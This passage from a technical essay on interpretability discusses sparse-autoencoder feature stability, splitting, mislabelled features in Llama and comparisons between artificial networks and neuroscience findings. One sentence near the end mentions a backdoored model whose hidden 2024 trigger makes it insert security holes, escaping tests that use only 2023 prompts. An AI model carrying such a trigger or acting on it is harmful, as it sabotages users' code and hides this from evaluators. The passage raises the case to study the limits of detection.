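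Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a partial reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries. On average, an entry had a match of at least 0.7 in about 75% of the other 95 autoencoders. We can't compare this directly with the 42%, because the model, the place in the network and the dictionary size all differed, and Paulo and Belrose had found that larger dictionaries overlap less.

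The type of autoencoder also mattered. Gerasimov and colleagues called an entry stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

| How the autoencoder keeps its code sparse | Entries active at once | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the sum of the coefficients | 62 | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
| A learned threshold for each entry | 58 | 88% | 3% | 62% |
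| Keeping only the largest coefficients | 64 | 89% | 10% | 52% |

The oldest method, in the top row, is by far the most stable, but it reconstructs the activations least accurately. Its stability doesn't prove that it finds the right features, because a strongly biased method can produce the same wrong answer every time.

In the main experiment, which used the method in the bottom row, removing some of the stable entries damaged both the rebuilt activations and the model's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable entries were also more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% of those for stable entries.

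Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable entries of different runs lie in much the same part of activation space, although their individual directions differ. They reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 of the known true features pointed in general directions and another 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but an entry for one of the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The reason may be that different runs can divide up the same plane differently. On the circle of weekdays, for example, one run could centre its entries on the days and another between them, and both could describe the circle well without sharing any entries.

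This helps defend the method, since a run that misses particular features may still find the region they lie in. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this explanation may not account for every unstable entry. The unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, so more training doesn't remove the problem.

They also tested a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few of its dictionary entries were stable, but automatic descriptions of the entries could still score highly. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that an entry corresponds to something the network has learned.

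### Splitting and merging

Researchers also have to choose how many entries a dictionary has. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers noticed that entries "split" as dictionaries grow. One entry for text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, became three in a larger dictionary, including one for the letters and one for the digits. Splitting would be harmless if larger dictionaries only added detail.

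Leask and colleagues tested that idea with eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries. They added single entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. An added entry should make the rebuilt activations more accurate if it carries information the smaller dictionary lacks, and less accurate if it repeats information already there, because that information is then counted twice. Both happened, so the smaller dictionaries lacked some features altogether.

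Some entries in the larger dictionaries also resembled several entries in a smaller one, which splitting can't explain. The coloured shapes show how this can happen. Suppose the directions for "blue" and "square" have length 1 and are perpendicular, and the activations for a blue square are their sum. A dictionary with separate entries for colours and shapes needs two coefficients of 1, totalling 2. A dictionary with a "blue square" entry of length 1 needs only one coefficient, √2, or about 1.41. Both rebuild the activations perfectly, but the combined entry has a lower penalty on its coefficients. Given enough entries, training therefore favours "blue square" even though the network handles colour and shape separately. The combined entry has a similarity of 0.71 to both "blue" and "square", so it would narrowly count as a match for either.

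Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary, to see whether they were combinations of simpler ones. It split an entry for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The researchers concluded that a dictionary's entries are often not the smallest units.

This counts against treating the entries as indivisible, but it doesn't show that the language model builds Einstein out of those parts. The second autoencoder is also trained to find sparse descriptions, so, like the first, it can favor convenient combinations. The direction for Einstein might resemble the direction for scientists only because the model treats the two similarly.

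Leask and colleagues suggest trying autoencoders of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, rather than giving up on autoencoders. Williams and colleagues go further and question whether splitting is a problem at all. It looks like one only if we assume that a network has a single true decomposition. Biologists don't need that assumption, since they can explain the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know.

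### Coffee and coffins

In their January 2026 study, Ronge and colleagues used published dictionaries for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 entries per layer. Another AI model had given each entry a short label based on texts that activated it. Ronge and colleagues checked whether selected entries responded as their labels implied, and whether strengthening or weakening an entry changed Llama's output accordingly.

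An entry in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fit its label well. It responded to passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and responded more strongly the more closely a sentence concerned coffee. The model normally continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but it wrote about coffee when the entry was strengthened.

Another entry, in layer 29, was labeled "references to coffee" but responded to the token "coff", and so also to "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally went on to mention a coffin, but when they suppressed the entry, it wrote "casket" instead.

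"The coffee feature activates on coffins" makes sense only if "feature" means a vehicle, since a coffin contains no coffee. The entry behaved consistently, and only its label was wrong. It responded to "coff", and suppressing it removed "coff" from the output, so it meets the definition of a variable one can intervene on. A direction for a piece of a word isn't very surprising at layer 29, which is near the end of the network, where the model has to select its next token. Anthropic's researchers had already suggested treating automatic labels as hypotheses.

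That defence works for this entry, but Ronge and colleagues found problems that relabelling may not fix. An entry labelled as being about drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", responded to "cup of poison" but not to the word "coffee" alone. Strengthening an entry for tennis changed the model's answer about its favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the answer became tennis only when the entry was strengthened further. An entry for climate change was active on 97% of tokens.

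Layer 18 alone had five entries with labels about coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to fit each label, such as "WiFi" for the café label, and measured how strongly all five entries responded to them. The matching entry responded most strongly for only two of the five lists. Someone who wanted to control what the model wrote about coffee couldn't tell from the labels which entry to use.

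Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand and said they lacked the resources for a representative sample. The study shows that bad labels are easy to find, but it doesn't measure how common they are. It also covers only one model and one set of dictionaries.

### Whether to define the term first

The case for defining "feature" starts from the worry that researchers find their own concepts in a model instead of the model's. If a developer searches a dictionary for "deception" and finds nothing, the model may still have the concept, because a larger dictionary, or one trained with another seed, might have included it. If she finds an entry with that label, it may respond to something else. To interpret either result, she needs to define what she was looking for.

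Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to state their claims in the language of causal inference. They distinguish three kinds of claim, using refusal as an example:

1. Association: certain activations predict that the model will refuse a request.
2. Intervention: changing those activations changes how often the model refuses.
3. Counterfactual: on a particular occasion when the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse.

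Evidence for one kind of claim doesn't establish the next. Steering a model along a refusal direction, for example, supports only the second.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That share depends on how strongly one reads verbs such as "encodes", which are as ambiguous as "represents" is in neuroscience.

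Joshi and colleagues define "feature" very loosely, as any subspace of a space of activations or transformed activations. Experiments must then determine whether a feature means anything. Accuracy and sparsity alone may not show which of several dictionaries is right, for example when one has separate entries for speech and music and another blends the two.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose principles for inferring a mechanism from observations. Researchers should treat the choice of unit, whether neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis to test. They should show that the model uses the information they have decoded, and then work out what the component does with it. Intervening on a component doesn't settle what it does, because the effect also depends on the rest of the network. For example, when researchers disable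 some of a language model's attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, later components partly make up for the loss.

Hu and colleagues offer the history of neuroscience as a warning. Neuroscientists first thought that selective neurons explained how the brain recognises objects, and they made progress by breaking that question into narrower ones about what information groups of cells carry and how later areas use it. On this account, more precise questions helped, which is not quite the same as agreeing on a definition of the unit. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) asks for more formality, pointing out that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

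Those who would rather wait argue that an early definition may pick out the wrong thing. Elhage and colleagues warned against committing to a definition too soon, and cited the philosopher Imre Lakatos on how often research forces people to rethink their definitions. Defining a feature as a neuron might have kept researchers from ever looking at directions, and defining it as a direction now might lead them to overlook circles.

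Others think prediction and control matter more than definitions. Ronge and colleagues compare AI models to drugs, which regulators approve on trial evidence even if nobody fully understands how the drugs work. In 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for a pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose measurable tasks related to their real goal and judge a method by how well it does on them.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it carries over to other situations, and cite probes built on sparse autoencoders that failed on data unlike their training data. In the example of the coloured shapes, if the training data contain every combination except blue triangles, a dictionary of those eight combinations and a dictionary of separate colours and shapes both rebuild the training data perfectly, but only the second can rebuild a blue triangle. The comparison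 with drugs has the same weakness, because a trial is useful only if its patients resemble the people who will later take the drug.

So prediction and intervention are enough for situations like those already tested. For new situations, researchers need reason to think that their units match the ones the network uses. A definition would tell them what kind of evidence to collect, but it couldn't replace the evidence. Several decompositions may be useful for different purposes, but in this example one of them makes a false prediction about the network.

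### Changes in method

In response, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the entries from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed the activations almost as accurately as an ordinary one. Pooling makes the result depend less on one seed, but entries that every run gets wrong in the same way would still be included.

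Barez and colleagues describe another approach, in which researchers train the network to have few connections or few active units, so that fewer features have to share a unit. Other methods break the network down into the transformations it performs instead of directions in its activations, which is closer to the idea of a feature as a step in an algorithm.

Joshi and colleagues favour changing the data. They describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of inputs that differ in some unknown set of concepts. Under stated assumptions, the method provably recovers the concepts that vary, except for their order and scale. If two concepts, such as sentiment and topic, always change together in the pairs, the method can't separate them.

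## How far the comparison between brains and artificial networks holds

Hu and colleagues' warning from neuroscience applies to AI only if brains and artificial networks are alike in the relevant ways. Researchers have looked for similarities by searching artificial networks for concept cells and place cells, and by using sparse autoencoders to study brains.

### Concept cells in CLIP

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, reported that some units in CLIP, a vision system OpenAI had trained to match images with text, responded to the same person or character in photographs, drawings and writing. According to OpenAI's summary, *multimodal neurons*, one unit responded to a spider, to an image of the word "spider" and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* mentions a unit for *Friends*, but none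 exactly for Jennifer Aniston.

The finance unit responded to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". When the researchers added dollar signs to a picture of a dog, CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. This suggests that the unit's activity affects the classification, but the dollar signs may also have activated other units. Stronger evidence came two years later from a language model trained only on text and then connected to an image system. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports that directly changing the activity of such units could remove concepts from the model's image captions.

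Goh and colleagues at OpenAI also found limits to explaining CLIP through single units. CLIP could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, but they found no San Francisco unit and suspected that the information lay along a direction or in some more complicated shape. After labelling more than 1,500 images, they found that some units behaved differently at medium and strong activations, so the images that activate a unit most strongly may not show what its weaker activity means.

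The comparison with concept cells also left out memory. Quian Quiroga had described the human cells as the end of a transformation from visual shapes to "conceptual memory-related information". *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* shortened this to "conceptual information", explaining that memory was less relevant. But many neuroscientists think concept cells serve memory, whereas CLIP processes each image without storing anything about it. The similarity is therefore in what the cells and CLIP's neurons respond to. CLIP's training offers a simple explanation for it, since pictures of spiders and pictures of the word "spider" tend to appear with similar text.

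### How a language model counts characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, compared a language model's features with place cells and worked out much of the mechanism behind those features. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. To break a line correctly, the model needs the number of characters already on the line, the line width and the length of the next word, but the tokens it receives don't come with character counts.

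They found ten dictionary entries whose activation depended on the number of characters since the last line break. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. The entries' active ranges resemble the place fields of cells along a corridor, except that the ranges get wider as the count grows. The researchers also averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation.

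The curve helps the model to detect the end of a line. Suppose, to simplify, that the counts lie on a circle, 2 degrees apart, and that the line widths lie on the same circle. An attention head rotates the current count by 10 degrees, or five characters, and compares it with the width:

match = cos(2° × (width − count − 5))

The match reaches its maximum of 1 when five characters are left, whether the line is 50 or 80 characters wide. If the count and the width were each represented by a single number, their product would keep growing with the count and would not peak near the end of the line.

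A single head's output is ambiguous, because in this example the match is the same with 2 characters left as with 8. Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of ambiguity in the model, where one head gave similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left. Other heads use different rotations, so the heads' combined output differs between the cases, much as a second motion-sensitive cell can resolve the ambiguity of the first. The model represents the space left and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a threshold on a weighted sum can separate words that fit from words that don't.

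The researchers tested this account in three ways:

- They removed the dimensions containing the curve from an early layer. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break.
- They took a line with 42 characters, subtracted the average activations for 42 and added those for another count. Changing six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.
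- They inserted "@@", which marks positions in some files that list changes to code. Heads that normally draw information from the previous line break now also drew it from the "@@", and the model became much less likely to break the line. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

These tests support the mechanism, and would do so even if nobody had discovered place cells, but they don't show that a rat's brain works similarly. The model's heads can draw directly on the token for the last line break, whereas a rat has no exact record of its path. Each of the main counting heads makes a rough estimate of the character count from the number of tokens since that line break and their average length, about four characters, and corrects it for unusually long or short tokens.

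T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in other models and found it clearly in most of them, but only weakly in GPT-2. The largest GPT-2 correctly predicted only 19.7% of line breaks, compared with 63.8% for the much smaller Pythia-410m, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. The layers where the count was easiest to read came later than in Claude. This work relied on probes and other correlational methods, so it doesn't show that these models use the count.

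### One measure for both

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, 2023) measured the interpretability of units and directions in networks and in brains. For each one, they found the five images that activated it most and used a second artificial network to calculate their average similarity to each other. Five pictures of cars score higher than a mixture of cars and cats. In tests on the early layers of an image classifier, the second network's judgments about which image would activate a unit agreed moderately well with people's.

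Klindt and colleagues found directions by grouping images that produced similar patterns of activity and using the centre of each group. In a classifier layer with 256 units, these directions were more interpretable than the units. Related tests gave the same result for two sets of recordings from the macaque's inferior temporal cortex and for brain scans of people looking at photographs. The researchers suggested that the brain might use superposition.

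The data are weak evidence for that. The main comparison used as many directions as units, so a rotated basis could explain the result without any superposition. Directions also did better than units in untrained networks. The method may be the reason, because the top images for a group's centre share a whole pattern of activity, while a unit's top images need only share high activity in that unit. The brain scans also can't show how single neurons behave, because each point in a scan combines the activity of many neurons.

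### Sparse autoencoders and brain recordings

*Beyond Black Boxes* (Freeman, Shamash and colleagues, 2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. This transformer predicts what a mouse is seeing from recordings of its visual cortex. The autoencoder turned 64 activations into 192 and kept only the largest 20 or so. The transformer's accuracy at identifying the direction of moving stripes fell from about 45% to just over 40% (chance was 12.5%). A typical unit in the autoencoder responded to 40% of the combinations of direction and flicker rate, compared with 90% for the transformer's original units. Disabling the units associated with a property made the transformer worse at predicting that property.

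These units describe the transformer rather than the mouse. Freeman and colleagues mapped the units' "receptive fields" using the stimuli the transformer predicted. Some of the extra selectivity comes from the method, which forces most units to be silent at any moment.

Other methods analyze the neural recordings directly. *A pipeline for interpretable neural latent discovery* presents software that learns a sparse dictionary from neural activity. The software recovered the correct features from artificial data, where those features were known in advance. *Interpretable deep learning for deconvolutional analysis of neural signals* describes a sparse network that separated two overlapping signals in dopamine neurons. One signal reflected how much an event stood out, and the other reflected the difference between the expected and actual reward.

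Sparse features may also help when researchers predict brain activity from word vectors. *Disentangling Superpositions* points out that if the vectors hold more features than dimensions, different combinations of features can make identical predictions. In the earlier example with three arrows 120 degrees apart, arrow A is the opposite of the sum of B and C, so a brain area that A excites would look the same as one that B and C inhibit. A sparse description can favour the simpler answer, but that preference depends partly on the assumption of sparsity.

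### Removing selective units

Hu and colleagues cite two studies of artificial networks in which a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the task (Morcos and colleagues, 2018; Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026). If a unit's tuning revealed its function, removing the most selective units should do the most damage. But Hu and colleagues also cite Bau and colleagues (2020), who found interpretable units that did affect a network's behaviour.

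Removing single units can mislead. Suppose five units each output 1 for cats and 0 for everything else, and the network answers "cat" when their sum is above 3. Removing any one unit leaves a sum of 4, so the answer stays the same, but removing two lowers the sum to 3 and the network misses every cat. A researcher who removed one unit at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Conversely, a unit that responds equally to everything may be essential, as many of the transistors in the microprocessor study were.

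Disabling part of a brain can also make that part seem to do more than it does. Briefly silencing one area of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts the bird's song, but birds with permanent damage there recover. The sudden silencing apparently also disturbs the areas that normally receive signals from it.

Combining interventions can reveal more than a single one. Hu and colleagues describe a mouse experiment in which neurons in both hemispheres were active before a planned movement. After researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to normal. When they silenced both sides, activity did not recover before the movement was due. So either side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which neither tuning curves nor silencing one side alone would have shown.

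### What full access makes easier

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, but electrodes in the human brain miss most of the neurons within range. Estimates of how selective brain neurons are therefore depend on guesses about the silent ones. Recording every unit removes this bias. It also avoids errors in spike sorting, which can mistake two neurons for one, so an artificial unit that seems to respond to two unrelated things really does.

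Interventions can be more exact in artificial networks than in brains. The current in the MT experiments excited many neurons around the electrode, and the standard engram tag marks cells active over a whole day. Gurnee and colleagues could change six dimensions of a model's activity without changing the others. An exact change can still push a network into a state that never occurs naturally, which is one reason to substitute activations typical of another count rather than arbitrary numbers.

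The same input also produces the same activations every time, if the researcher fixes any random settings. Researchers therefore don't need to average over repetitions, and they can't mistake a weak response for noise. Responses still vary between inputs, so researchers need to test many inputs, but each only once.

Researchers can read an artificial network's weights, so they can check explanations that neuroscientists often have to infer. Hubel and Wiesel, for example, couldn't read the connections that their theory of simple cells assumed. Gurnee and colleagues used attention heads' weights to predict that different heads would respond at different distances from the end of a line, and the measured responses matched the prediction.

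Finally, researchers can retrain a network with different data or a different random seed, and save copies of it during training. Neuroscientists cannot raise the same kitten once with vertical stripes and again with horizontal ones. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines. Removing the dimensions for the character count had no effect early in training, but began to have one as the curve formed. Saved copies can thus show when a network comes to depend on a structure, and retraining can show whether the structure reappears or was an accident of one run.

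### What it leaves unsolved

Researchers with full access to a network still have to choose which inputs to try. Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of features related to line breaks but couldn't tell them apart by reading the passages that activated them. The differences became clear when they tested the features on text they had wrapped at known widths. Someone who tested the model with the hidden 2024 trigger only on prompts that gave the year as 2023 could record every activation and never see it insert a security hole.

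They also have to choose which units to describe. The character count can be described as ten dictionary entries or as one curve, and both reconstruct the activations well. Gurnee and colleagues found the curve simpler, but they discovered it through the entries. An earlier attempt with probes alone had failed because they were looking for the wrong quantities. The move away from single neurons is also open to question. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in one part of a language model give as sparse a description as autoencoder features do.

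The hardest step is from a causal effect to a meaning. We can say that the counting curve represents either "characters since the last line break" or "characters since the last marker where a count should start". In ordinary prose the two are the same, just as small dark moving things in a pond are usually bugs. The "@@" test separates them, but we can call the result an "illusion" only if we assume that the model should have ignored the marker. This assumption is reasonable because training rewards correct predictions and the marker led to a wrong one. But that reason comes from the purpose of the training, and we could not have learned it from recordings or interventions alone.

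### Are brains more orderly?

Brains also have constraints that many artificial networks lack, and these may make the brain's codes easier to interpret. Long connections use space and energy, which may be why neurons with similar tuning often lie close together. The MT experiments depended on this arrangement, since a current that excited neurons with random preferences would have had no consistent effect. Units in an ordinary artificial layer have no such spatial arrangement, and reordering them along with their connections does not change what the network computes.

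In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove that limited energy can also favour neurons that each encode one variable. Their proof assumes that activity can't be negative and that the amount it varies is fixed. The table gives an example with two independent variables, x and y, which are never negative and each have a mean and variance of 1. It compares the energy use of three neurons, measured as average squared activity.

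| Neuron's activity | Mean | Variance | Energy cost | Possible as a firing rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 0.71x + 0.71y | 1.41 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| 0.71x − 0.71y | 0 | 1 | 1 | No, it is negative half the time |

A neuron that subtracts one variable from the other would use the least energy, but it would need a negative firing rate, which is impossible. Of the two neurons that are possible, the one that encodes a single variable uses less energy. In simulations, units each encoded a single variable when the variables were sparse and the units' activity couldn't be negative, but they continued to mix variables if either condition was missing.

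Zhou and Klindt offer this as a possible explanation for grandmother cells, but the variable a neuron encodes could equally be the height of a face's eyes. The proof also requires exactly as many neurons as variables, and with fewer neurons the best code is generally nonlinear. The argument isn't specific to brains, since many artificial units can't have negative outputs either, and training often penalises large weights. But it doesn't apply to the lists of numbers that language models pass between layers, which can be negative.

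Recordings suggest that any such pressure on the brain is limited, since face cells mix many dimensions and some concept cells respond to several people. Naming a cell after its preferred stimulus has often misled researchers studying the visual cortex. If brains are even somewhat more orderly than language models, naming units this way should work even less well in a language model.
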